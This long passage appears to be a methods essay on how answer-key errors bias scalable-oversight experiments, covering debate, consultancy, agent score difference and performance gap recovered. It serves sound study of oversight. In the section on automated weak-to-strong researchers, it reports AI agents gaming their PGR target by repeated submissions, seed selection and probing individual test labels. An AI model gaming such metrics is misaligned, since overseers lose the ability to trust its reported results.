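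Only questions whose keyed answer is wrong should count towards *e* in the formula. Counting every flawed question puts the ceiling too low and can make an honest overseer look like a copier. In CMT-Benchmark, 30 of the 50 questions were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 40%, yet all three models scored above 50% before any correction. They could have done so without repeating the key's mistakes, because many of the faults were missing assumptions, and a model that guesses what the question-writer intended can still give the keyed answer.

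None of these models was overseeing anything. The arithmetic carries over to an oversight experiment, but the gains do not because, as before, a flawed key lowers a better overseer's score more. With open answers and *e* at 40%, someone who is truly right on 80% of questions scores 48% and would gain 32 points from a perfect key, while a non-expert who is right on 30% scores 18% and would gain 12. An overseer who consults an AI may also share more or fewer of the key's errors than the AI does alone.

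Changing the format can also change the formula. Oversight experiments often make a two-answer item by pairing the keyed answer with a wrong one. If the keyed answer is also wrong, there may be no correct option, and the two-answer formula no longer applies because it assumes that one option is always right.

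## Comparing two oversight protocols

Researchers usually run oversight experiments to find out which of two protocols works better. In the running example, protocol A has a true accuracy of 75% and protocol B 85%, but they score 70% and 78%, so a ten-point gap shows up as eight. If the overseers' errors are independent of the key's, the slope in the earlier table applies to gaps between protocols as well as to single scores:

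measured gap = *J* × true gap, where *J* = 1 − *e*(1 + *c*)

The shrink factor, *J*, is known in medical research as Youden's J and equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here the key acts as a test for right verdicts. Its sensitivity is the probability that it marks a right verdict correct, 1 − *e*, and its specificity is the probability that it marks a wrong verdict incorrect, 1 − *ec*. On two-answer items, *J* is positive as long as the key is wrong less than half the time, so B still scores higher than A.

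That only holds if both protocols have the same *J*, which can easily differ between published results from different test sets. If the key is wrong on 5% of A's items and 15% of B's, A scores 72.5% and B scores 74.5%, so B's true ten-point advantage appears to be only two points.

### The cost in sample size

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of verdicts an experiment needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so key errors multiply it by about 1/*J*², or 1.56 when *J* is 0.8. The full calculation gives a larger increase. To detect a difference between scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it), each group needs

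*n* = 7.849 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

verdicts. That is 248 for the true accuracies of 75% and 85%, and 468 for the scores of 70% and 78%, or 1.89 times as many. The additional increase arises because key errors also pull both scores towards 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

| Key error rate (two answers) | Measured gap | Verdicts needed per group | Power with 248 per group |
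|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 248 | 80% |
| 5% | 9 points | 340 | 67% |
| 10% | 8 points | 468 | 53% |
| 20% | 6 points | 945 | 30% |

An experimenter who plans for the true gap between the two protocols but overlooks a 10% error rate in the answer key has little better than an even chance of detecting the gap.

Testing both protocols on the same questions takes fewer questions than testing them on separate sets. Only questions where the two verdicts differ affect the measured gap between the protocols, so they are the natural ones to re-mark. When each question has two possible answers, an error in the key doesn't change the number of these questions, but it does give the mark to the wrong protocol. Suppose B alone is right on 15% of questions and A alone on 5%. The experiment then needs about 150 questions with a perfect key and 238 with a 10% error rate, which is 1.59 times as many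 and close to 1/*J*².

### When the worse protocol scores higher

On items with two possible answers, the true gap between protocols A and B is B's lead on correctly keyed items plus its lead on wrongly keyed items, each weighted by its share of the test. The measured gap subtracts the second term instead of adding it, so a protocol can lose the comparison because it is much better on wrongly keyed items.

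Suppose A relies on an AI assistant that was trained on the textbook used to write the key. A's overseers are still right on 750 of 1,000 items, but they now repeat 79 of the key's 100 errors. B's errors are still independent of the key's.

| Protocol | Right on 900 correctly keyed items | Right on 100 wrongly keyed items | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 729 | 21 | 75% | 80.8% |
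| B | 765 | 85 | 85% | 78.0% |

B is ten points better but scores almost three points lower. A reader could not detect this from the scores, since 80.8% is well below the 90% ceiling. A larger sample would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

The ranking can also reverse when nobody copies anything. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 800 easy items and 80 of 200 hard ones, so *e* is still 10%. Protocol C is right on 92% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, while protocol D is right on 88% and 75%. Within each group, the overseers' errors are independent of the key's. D's true accuracy is higher, at 85.4% against C's 83.6%, but D scores only 79.9% against the key, while C scores 81.9%. On the hard items *J* is only 0.2, so D's 25-point lead there shrinks to five points, while C's four-point lead on the easy items shrinks only to 3.8. This is worrying for oversight research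 because the protocols most worth finding are those that help on hard questions.

With more than two options, *J* can differ between protocols even on the same items. One protocol may have a higher *c* because it steers mistaken overseers towards the option that misled the key's author. At 75% accuracy and a 10% key error rate, raising *c* from one third to 1 adds 1.7 points to the score, which could decide a close comparison.

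### When the key assigns the roles

In many debate experiments, researchers use the answer key to label the debaters before anyone gives a verdict. They assign one debater to each of a question's two answers, and count the one defending the keyed answer as honest and the other as dishonest. If the key is wrong and the other answer is right, the "honest" debater is defending a falsehood. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single adviser defends the keyed answer half the time and the other answer the rest of the time.

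An error in the answer key swaps the "honest" and "dishonest" roles. In a debate, this swap does not affect the judge's accuracy beyond the usual marking error rate *e*, because the judge hears both sides either way. It matters more for results reported separately by role. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges with an AI consultant were right 74% of the time when it defended the keyed answer and 87% when it defended the other, so they sided with the "honest" consultant 74% of the time and the "dishonest" one 13%. If those were the true rates, a key with 10% independent errors would change them to about 68% and 19%, reducing the apparent advantage of honesty from 61 percentage points to 49.

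A model may also argue badly for a false answer, even when the key marks that answer correct. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project dropped mainly because GPT-4T and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently enough for incorrect answers on easy questions. If the key is wrong, the debater labeled honest has to defend the false answer, so this weakness would put it at a disadvantage, and its losses would count as successful deception by its opponent.

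In the main study by Michael and colleagues, human debaters argued about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, before judges who had not read the stories. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The team instructed judges to choose the answer the question writer had marked as correct, and showed them that answer after each session. A judge who suspected a mistake in the key would therefore do best by choosing the answer they thought was marked correct, even if they believed it was wrong. Under that instruction, there is little reason to expect the judges' errors to be independent of errors in the key.

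Every annotator with unlimited reading time had chosen the keyed answer to each question used. The debaters still rated 3% of keyed answers as incorrect to some degree and 10% as completely arguable. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, though they note the limit may be higher because debaters could sometimes guess which answer the writer intended.

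They also checked the judges' mistakes for bad questions, which accounted for 13% of the mistakes in debates and 4% in consultancies. Each condition had roughly 25 mistakes, so these percentages represent about three bad questions in debates and one in consultancies. Excluding them would widen the ten-point gap by about a point. They did not check verdicts that matched the key.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. The team filtered the QuALITY questions in a similar way and also kept only those whose answers annotators had rated unambiguous.

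Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often judges chose its side, which requires no answer key. To test whether truth had an advantage, they used the key to give each debater separate Elo ratings (the chess rating system) for arguing correct and incorrect answers. If the correct side truly wins 80% of debates between equally skilled opponents, its advantage is 241 Elo points. With 10% key errors, it appears to win 74%, an advantage of 182 points. If it truly wins 90%, the same error rate reduces its advantage from 382 points to 263. Key errors therefore reduce the measured advantage more when the true advantage is larger. This would weaken the study's finding that the advantage of arguing the correct answer grows as debaters become more persuasive, but would not create it.

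### The 2025 benchmark

Judge accuracy can be a misleading way to rank protocols. A judge who believes whatever the AI says will be very accurate if the AI happens to be truthful, even though nobody is overseeing it. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They call this the agent score difference:

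ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. If the key swaps the two answers, the same behaviour gives an ASD of −0.29, and the protocol appears to reward lying.

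The team used 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The dataset's own answers served as the key, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer for each question. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The published results use a different scoring rule, the Brier score, which gives ASD a range of −2 to 2. ASD was 1.37 to 1.42 for the four versions of debate, 1.24 for a judge with no help, and 0.28 to 0.37 for the four versions of consultancy.

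Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's side at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. Debate's much smaller lead over an unaided judge is therefore the more informative result.

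If the key swapped the true and false answers on a random 10% of questions, every ASD would shrink by a fifth. The best debate version's lead over the unaided judge would fall from 0.19 to 0.15, and its lead over the best consultancy version from 1.06 to 0.84. Swaps are unlikely here because Claude wrote each alternative to be wrong, so where the keyed answer is also wrong, both answers are probably false. If the judge's preferences between two false answers average to zero, a 10% error rate would shrink the ASDs by only a tenth.

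Neither kind of random error changes the ranking, but errors that favour one protocol could. Debate's lead over the unaided judge is small, at about 19 points of ASD in total across the 100 questions. In an extreme case, debate would completely convince the judge of a wrong keyed answer that the unaided judge would have confidently rejected in favour of the true one. Correcting one such question would cut that lead by eight points, so correcting three would reverse the ranking.

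### The 2026 weak-judge study

Elasky and colleagues did not assign sides in their debates. A proposer model writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the weaker model then gives its verdict. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Because the answer key doesn't determine the models' roles, an error in the key affects only the marking.

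The code questions were 976 problems from CodeContests+, and the logic questions were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The answer key was a set of hidden tests for the code problems and the exact target grid for the puzzles. The main measure was macro-F1. F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions the judge recognises, and macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "incorrect" verdicts. The team chose it because accuracy rewards a judge who approves nearly everything. The table also gives the gap in accuracy, with and without a further 10% of independent key errors.

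| Debater / judge | Task | Macro-F1 gap, debate minus consultancy | Accuracy gap | Accuracy gap with 10% key errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.4 | +5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +10.9 | +8.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +11.0 | +8.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |

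Debate's macro-F1 lead was statistically significant for the first three pairs but not for the last two. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they could reliably have detected gaps of about 3 and 5 points for those two pairs. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, the true gaps would have to be about 4 and 6 points to be as easy to detect.

Independent errors are an optimistic assumption for code, because tests can wrongly pass faulty programs or wrongly reject sound ones, and a single error rate for the key doesn't distinguish the two. For the larger Qwen pair, almost all of debate's advantage came from rejecting faulty programs. If the tests wrongly pass 20% of the faulty programs, which makes the key wrong on about 5% of all items, the accuracy gap falls from 7.4 points to 4.5. If the same number of key errors come instead from tests that reject sound programs, the gap stays at 7.4.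 The macro-F1 gap falls to about 11 points in the first case and 13 in the second.

Errors in the answer key are less of a problem for the logic results. If a target grid were wrong, a correct solution would be marked wrong, but a faulty solution would almost never match the grid, so most of debate's advantage in those results would remain.

The choice of judge and judge prompt is a larger source of uncertainty in these results than errors in the answer key. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler judge prompt cut the macro-F1 gap from 14.0 points to 7.3, and a stronger judge with the original prompt cut it to 3.3.

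### A possible reversal on BigCodeBench

In a February 2026 post, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako had reported nearly the opposite result. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. In one set of coding debates, where two models each defended a solution, judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 39% under consultancy. The post's explanation is that judges were too easily persuaded by confident arguments. The later paper attributes the high approval rate to faulty tests and unclear specifications.

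The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems, and some of its tests were clearly faulty. One problem specifies a series from 1 to 10 January, including both dates, but its test checks for nine entries. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so a correct verdict was scored as a mistake. Elasky and colleagues argue that such faults hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by pointing out that correct code will fail a faulty test.

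Faulty tests would have to account for most of the failures to explain the whole difference. Even if half of the failed solutions were sound and the judge approved all of them, it would still have approved 80% of the faulty ones. For that rate to fall to consultancy's 39%, about five in six failed solutions would have to be sound.

Broken tests could account for most of the debaters' failures if nobody had repaired them. Both debaters passed the tests in 82% of rounds, and the team's early checks had found broken tests in 15% of the original tasks. The post says the debates used a cleaned version of the benchmark, but the paper says they used BigCodeBench itself. The post also reports that the repairs raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points, but a rise in overall accuracy does not show that the gap between protocols changed.

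Debate also scored lower than consultancy on ARC-AGI puzzles, where the answer key is an exact grid. With one proposer and no selection among candidate speeches, the GPT-5 judge scored 72.6% with debate and 78.0% with consultancy. Faulty software tests can't explain that result, so weak judging probably accounts for at least part of debate's lower scores.

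## Computing performance gap recovered with a flawed key

A ten-point gain means more on a task where experts beat the unaided overseer by 15 points than on one where they beat her by 50. Performance gap recovered (PGR) adjusts for this by expressing the overseer's gain as a share of the available gap:

PGR = (overseer − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

An overseer who does no better than the baseline gets 0, and one who matches the ceiling gets 1.

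Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one without copying its mistakes. They fine-tuned (trained further) a small model on a dataset's labels and used its accuracy as the baseline. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's predictions, including the mistakes. This student's accuracy takes the place of the overseer's in the formula. The ceiling was the accuracy of another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on the dataset's own labels.

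Across 22 language tasks, the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 25% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. Changing the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions raised the median to nearly 80%. PGR was usually only about 10% when the task was to predict which ChatGPT reply a person had preferred. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same definition of PGR.

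The datasets' labels, which Burns and colleagues call "ground truth", can contain errors like any other answer key. The same kind of label is used to train the ceiling model and to calculate all three scores, so label errors can affect the ratio in more than one place.

### When key errors cancel

Suppose the same key marks the baseline, the overseer and the ceiling, and the errors of all three are independent of the key's. Each measured score is then *m* = *Ja* + *ec*, where *J* is the shrink factor. Subtracting one score from another removes *ec*, and dividing one gap by another removes *J*:

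measured PGR = [*J* × (overseer − baseline)] / [*J* × (ceiling − baseline)] = true PGR

If the ceiling in the running example is a separate expert whose true accuracy is 90%, she scores 82% against a key with a 10% error rate on two-answer items. Protocol A's true PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.50, and its measured PGR is (70 − 58)/(82 − 58) = 0.50. Protocol B's true and measured PGR are both 0.83. Apart from chance variation, the experimenter gets the true PGR without knowing *e*.

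This works only if *J* is the same for all three. *J* can differ if the experimenter takes the baseline from one test set and the ceiling from another, or if the key's errors cluster on hard items. In the earlier test, the key was wrong on 20 of 800 easy items and 80 of 200 hard ones. Suppose the baseline is right on 65% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, and the expert is right on 90% of both. Two protocols each raise true accuracy from 60% to 75%, so both have a true PGR of 0.50.

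| Where the protocol helps | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | True PGR | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard items | 72.5% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Only easy items | 83.75% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The protocol that helps on hard items appears about half as good as the other because errors in the key shrink measured gains most on those items, as they did for protocol D.

### Using the key as the expert

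An experimenter who has no separate expert and uses the key as one will understate protocol A's PGR. Marked against itself, the key scores 100%, so A's PGR comes out as (70 − 58)/(100 − 58) = 0.29. But the key is right on only 90% of items, the same as the separate expert, so A recovers half of the true gap.

The mistake is to score the overseer against a key that contains errors while treating the key itself as fully correct. An overseer who was right on every item would score only 90% and get a PGR of 0.76, even though she was more accurate than the people who wrote the key.

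The choice of ceiling visibly changes PGR on real data. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, which predates the measure, scores rose from 57.2% to 75.4%. That rise gives a PGR of 0.55 if the ceiling is the estimated expert score of 90%, but 0.43 if it is the 100% that the key automatically gets when graded against itself. A better ceiling than the estimate would have been the actual score of an expert who answered the same questions and lost marks to the same key's errors.

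### A ceiling that repeats the key's errors

A separate ceiling can still be too high if it repeats the key's errors, a particular risk for a model trained on labels from the same source. Suppose such a model is truly right on 90% of items but repeats 50 of the key's 100 errors. It scores 90% against the key, instead of the 82% it would score if its errors were independent and matched only 10 of the key's. Protocol A's PGR then becomes (70 − 58)/(90 − 58) = 0.375.

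| Ceiling (true accuracy 90% in each case) | Ceiling's measured score | PGR, protocol A | PGR, protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate expert with independent errors | 82% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Model that repeats half of the key's errors | 90% | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| The key itself | 100% | 0.29 | 0.48 |

In every row, A's PGR is three fifths of B's. When two protocols share a baseline and ceiling, the ratio of their PGRs doesn't depend on the ceiling, so an inflated ceiling doesn't affect which one scores higher. It does affect claims such as "the protocol recovers most of the gap" and comparisons between studies that used different ceilings.

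Some flaws in the training labels have little effect on the ceiling. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified mathematical version of weak-to-strong training with random noise in the labels. The noise adds an error of σ²*d*/*M* to the ceiling model, where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of dimensions the strong model uses to represent the task, and *M* is the number of labelled examples. With enough examples, this error becomes negligible. A recurring mistake, such as labellers preferring the longer of two answers, doesn't average out, and more examples teach it to the model more reliably.

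If the overseer's answers repeat the key's errors but the ceiling's answers don't, PGR comes out too high. In the earlier case, protocol A's overseers copied 79 of the key's errors through their AI assistant and scored 80.8%. With the separate expert's 82% as the ceiling, the computed PGR is 0.95, but the true value is still 0.50.

### A gap too small to divide by

PGR becomes erratic when the ceiling is barely above the baseline, because a small chance change in either score can greatly change the ratio. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. They tested whether a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, could still recover the right answer when the prompt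 named Bob. They scored this by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one.

On a dataset about who wrote which book, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the PGRs for different probing methods ranged from 5.38 to −23.80. Mallen and colleagues call such values "noisy and heavy tailed". They averaged the AUROC scores across datasets before calculating the ratio, which gave a PGR of 0.75 for their best method. Averaging the eleven datasets' separate PGRs would have given 0.27, mostly because two datasets had almost no gap to recover.

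Other researchers have responded to the problem by leaving out results. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models and excluded 4 of 25 datasets because the teacher, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, and leaves it blank on two of four tasks for one pair of models. These exclusions are sensible, but an average over the remaining tasks does not describe the full set.

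Key errors make the problem worse by shrinking the measured gap. Suppose the baseline's true accuracy is 60% and the ceiling's is 65%, each tested on a separate set of 1,000 two-answer items. With a perfect key, the five-point gap is 2.3 times its standard error, just enough to distinguish it from zero at the usual 5% level. With a 10% key error rate, the measured gap is four points, only 1.8 times its standard error. The experimenter then can't be confident that there is any gap to recover and should not report a PGR.

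### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents PGR as a target to optimise. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings as they looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters.

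The main task was to predict which of two chat replies the dataset marked as preferred. The training labels and some of the test labels came from the chat preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The other test labels came from the reward model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

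Independent label errors can't explain that result, because they cancel out in the performance gap recovered. If the result holds up, a student that never trained directly on the preference labels learned to predict them almost as well as a copy that did. That would be impressive preference prediction, but it wouldn't show that the student can tell which reply is better.

Suppose the labellers tend to choose a confident reply over a correct one. The teacher learns this bias from its training labels and passes some of it to the student. The ceiling learns it directly, and both the student and the ceiling score higher on the test labels because of it. A PGR of 0.97 would then partly measure how well the student had recovered the labellers' bias. Using test labels from other datasets protects against the quirks of one group of labellers, but not against a preference for confident replies that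 most people share. The same limitation applies to the PGR of about 10% that Burns and colleagues found for ChatGPT replies, since their label recorded only which reply a person had preferred.

The way the agents searched is another reason to doubt the PGR of 0.97. They could submit predictions any number of times and received a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. In one extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether PGR rose.

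Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But even without gaming, selection favours methods that agree with the key, and matching a wrong label raises a method's score as much as matching a right one.

The team also tried two of the agents' chat methods on judging mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. Judging a mathematical answer depends less on taste than judging a chat reply, so the 0.94 on mathematics is probably better evidence that the method recovers correct judgements than the 0.97 on chat. It is not conclusive, because agents working directly on the mathematics task found that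 the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so a model can score well without checking the reasoning.

In a production test on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the methods improved results on chat helpfulness data by 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods and give its PGR on the original chat task as 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore not have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the production model, and they had tried only a simple way of asking it to choose between replies.

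### What to report beside PGR

A PGR should appear with the three raw scores used to calculate it. Wen and colleagues give their main result as a ratio without the accuracies of the teacher and the ceiling, though they describe the gap as substantial. If the ceiling was 20 points above the teacher, the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 represents about 15 points of accuracy, but if it was 5 points above, the rise represents less than 4. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found the differences in PGR between weak models uninformative and used test accuracy for its main results.

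Raw scores also show when a higher PGR belongs to a less accurate model. Burns and colleagues used an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise two stronger ones:

| Student | Accuracy after weak supervision | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The second student is more accurate but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. In the simulations by Dong and colleagues, PGR could fall as the weak teacher received more labelled data. More data makes the teacher more accurate, which leaves the student a smaller gap to recover.

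The report should also state who or what produced the ceiling, which labels it learned from, and whether it was scored with the same key on the same items. If the ceiling is a model, its training matters too. When Burns and colleagues gave their student an extra round of training on the text of chat replies, they gave the ceiling the same training, and PGR still rose by about 10–20%. With the old ceiling, the increase would have included gains unrelated to weak supervision.

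Finally, the ratio needs an interval of its own. If the three scores come from separate sets of items and the gap is well above zero, the standard error of PGR is approximately

√[*s*ₒ² + (1 − *P*)²*s*_b² + *P*²*s*_c²] / (ceiling − baseline)

where *P* is the PGR and *s*ₒ, *s*_b and *s*_c are the standard errors of the overseer's, baseline's and ceiling's scores. With 1,000 items per condition, protocol A's PGR of 0.50 has a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.64. A perfect key would narrow it to 0.39 to 0.61, so independent key errors cost precision even though they leave the expected PGR unchanged.

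When all three conditions use the same items, the experimenter can instead draw random samples of the items with replacement, recalculate all three scores and the PGR for each sample, and use the middle 95% of the PGRs as the interval. Neither method accounts for errors that the ceiling shares with the key. In the running example, if the ceiling shared half of the key's errors, the PGR would fall from 0.50 to 0.375, nearly to the bottom of the interval, and testing more items would not reveal this bias.

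## Checking whether overseer and key make the same mistakes

To see how much shared mistakes matter, we can drop the assumption that the overseer's errors are independent of the key's and count the marks again.

### The score when errors overlap

Against a perfect key, an overseer who is right on a share *a* of two-answer items would score *a*. A flawed key costs her a mark wherever she is right and the key is wrong, which happens on a share *e* − *r* of the items. It also gives her a mark wherever both are wrong, a share *r*. So

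*m* = *a* − (*e* − *r*) + *r* = *a* − *e* + 2*r*

The table shows the result for 1,000 items with *a* at 75% and *e* at 10%.

| Key errors the overseer repeats, out of 100 | Shared-error rate (*r*) | Measured score (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 25 (independent errors) | 2.5% | 70% |
| 50 | 5% | 75% |
| 100 | 10% | 85% |

A flawed key can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. The two effects cancel when the overseer repeats exactly half of the key's errors. Very accurate overseers make too few mistakes for a flawed key to raise their scores. An overseer who is right on 97% of these items makes 30 mistakes, so she can score at most 93%.

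In a comparison of protocols A and B, B's measured lead is its true lead plus 2(*r*_B − *r*_A). When A's overseers copied 79 of the key's errors, *r* was 7.9% for A and 1.5% for B, so B's true ten-point lead was measured as a 2.8-point deficit. With more than two options, the formula becomes *m* = *a* − *e* + *r*(1 + *c*), where *c* is again the chance that a wrong overseer matches a wrong key.

Researchers often report the overlap as a correlation, φ, between two raters' errors. It converts to *r* as follows:

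*r* = *e*(1 − *a*) + φ√[*e*(1 − *e*)*a*(1 − *a*)]

In the running example, each 0.1 of correlation adds about 2.6 points to the score, and a correlation of 0.19 is enough to hide the key's errors completely.

### Items that mislead everyone

Overseers can share the key's errors without copying anything, because the same items are hard for both. In the earlier test with 200 hard items, protocol C's overseers shared about 42 errors per 1,000 items with the key. If their errors had been independent of the key's across the whole test, the expected number would have been 16.

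In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured how strongly model errors cluster. They gave 32 language models from ten developers 1,000 items from each of three language-inference tasks. In two of the tasks, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the key.

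All 32 models disagreed with the key on 38 items in one task, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item. On the task with 38, the models were wrong 34% of the time on average, so the chance that all 32 would independently miss a given item is about one in a quadrillion.

Li and colleagues point out that differences in difficulty could also produce this clustering, but ordinary difficulty isn't enough. If an item is so hard that the models guess among three options, each misses it two thirds of the time, and 32 misses in a row would still almost never happen. Getting about 36 items that every model misses would take roughly 50 items on which each model is wrong 99% of the time. Such items must lead every model towards the same judgement, either because they contain a trap or because the key is wrong.

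The study also expresses the overlap as a number of "effective votes". By this measure, which treats every departure from the key as an error, the 32 models count as only about two independent judges. That implies an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 between two models' errors. If a model wrote the key in the running example and the overseer's errors had a 0.45 correlation with the model's, she would score about 82% instead of 70%.

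### Shared sources

The key and the overseer can pick up the same mistakes from a textbook or a dataset. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied some of their wrong labels unchanged from older datasets. A model that learned from one of those older datasets could match a wrong key in a benchmark it had never seen.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' published answers to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, the benchmark used in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random choice. In a second comparison, using a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. The 60% and 42% figures are estimates of *c*, not *r*, because they cover only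 the questions that both models missed.

The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure:

κ_p = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each samples its answer from its own stated probabilities. The expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models of the same accuracy. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

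Wrong keys might explain some of the trend towards more similar errors in stronger models. If two models both give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question, either measure counts this as a shared mistake. Suppose a key has 50 errors. Two models both miss 100 correctly keyed four-option questions, choosing the same wrong option on a third of them, and both give the true answer on 40 of the wrongly keyed ones. Across these 140 questions, they appear to share a wrong answer 52% of the time. A stronger pair both miss only 20 correctly keyed questions, again choosing the same wrong option on a third of them, and both give the true answer on 45 of the wrongly keyed ones. Their apparent overlap is 80%, although their real mistakes are no more alike. The trend may be real, but its size is uncertain without corrected keys.

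Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for the others. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. Both effects follow from the formula. A weaker model is wrong on most of the questions that the key-writing model gets wrong, and often gains marks by giving the same wrong answer, while a stronger model answers many of them correctly and is marked wrong.

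Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models graded free-text answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges in the study tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

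### Keys that a model helped to write

The overseer and the key can also share mistakes because of how the key was made. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers. Each contributor entered a question and an answer, and five AI models then attempted the question. The platform accepted it only if at most three models matched the contributor's answer. Many contributors revised their questions after seeing the models' replies, and some revised their answers.

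Later, an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, which led to 12 revisions and the removal of three questions. During further model runs, the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The published results use the corrected key, so up to three of the 88 questions credited to GPT-5.5 Pro depend on these corrections.

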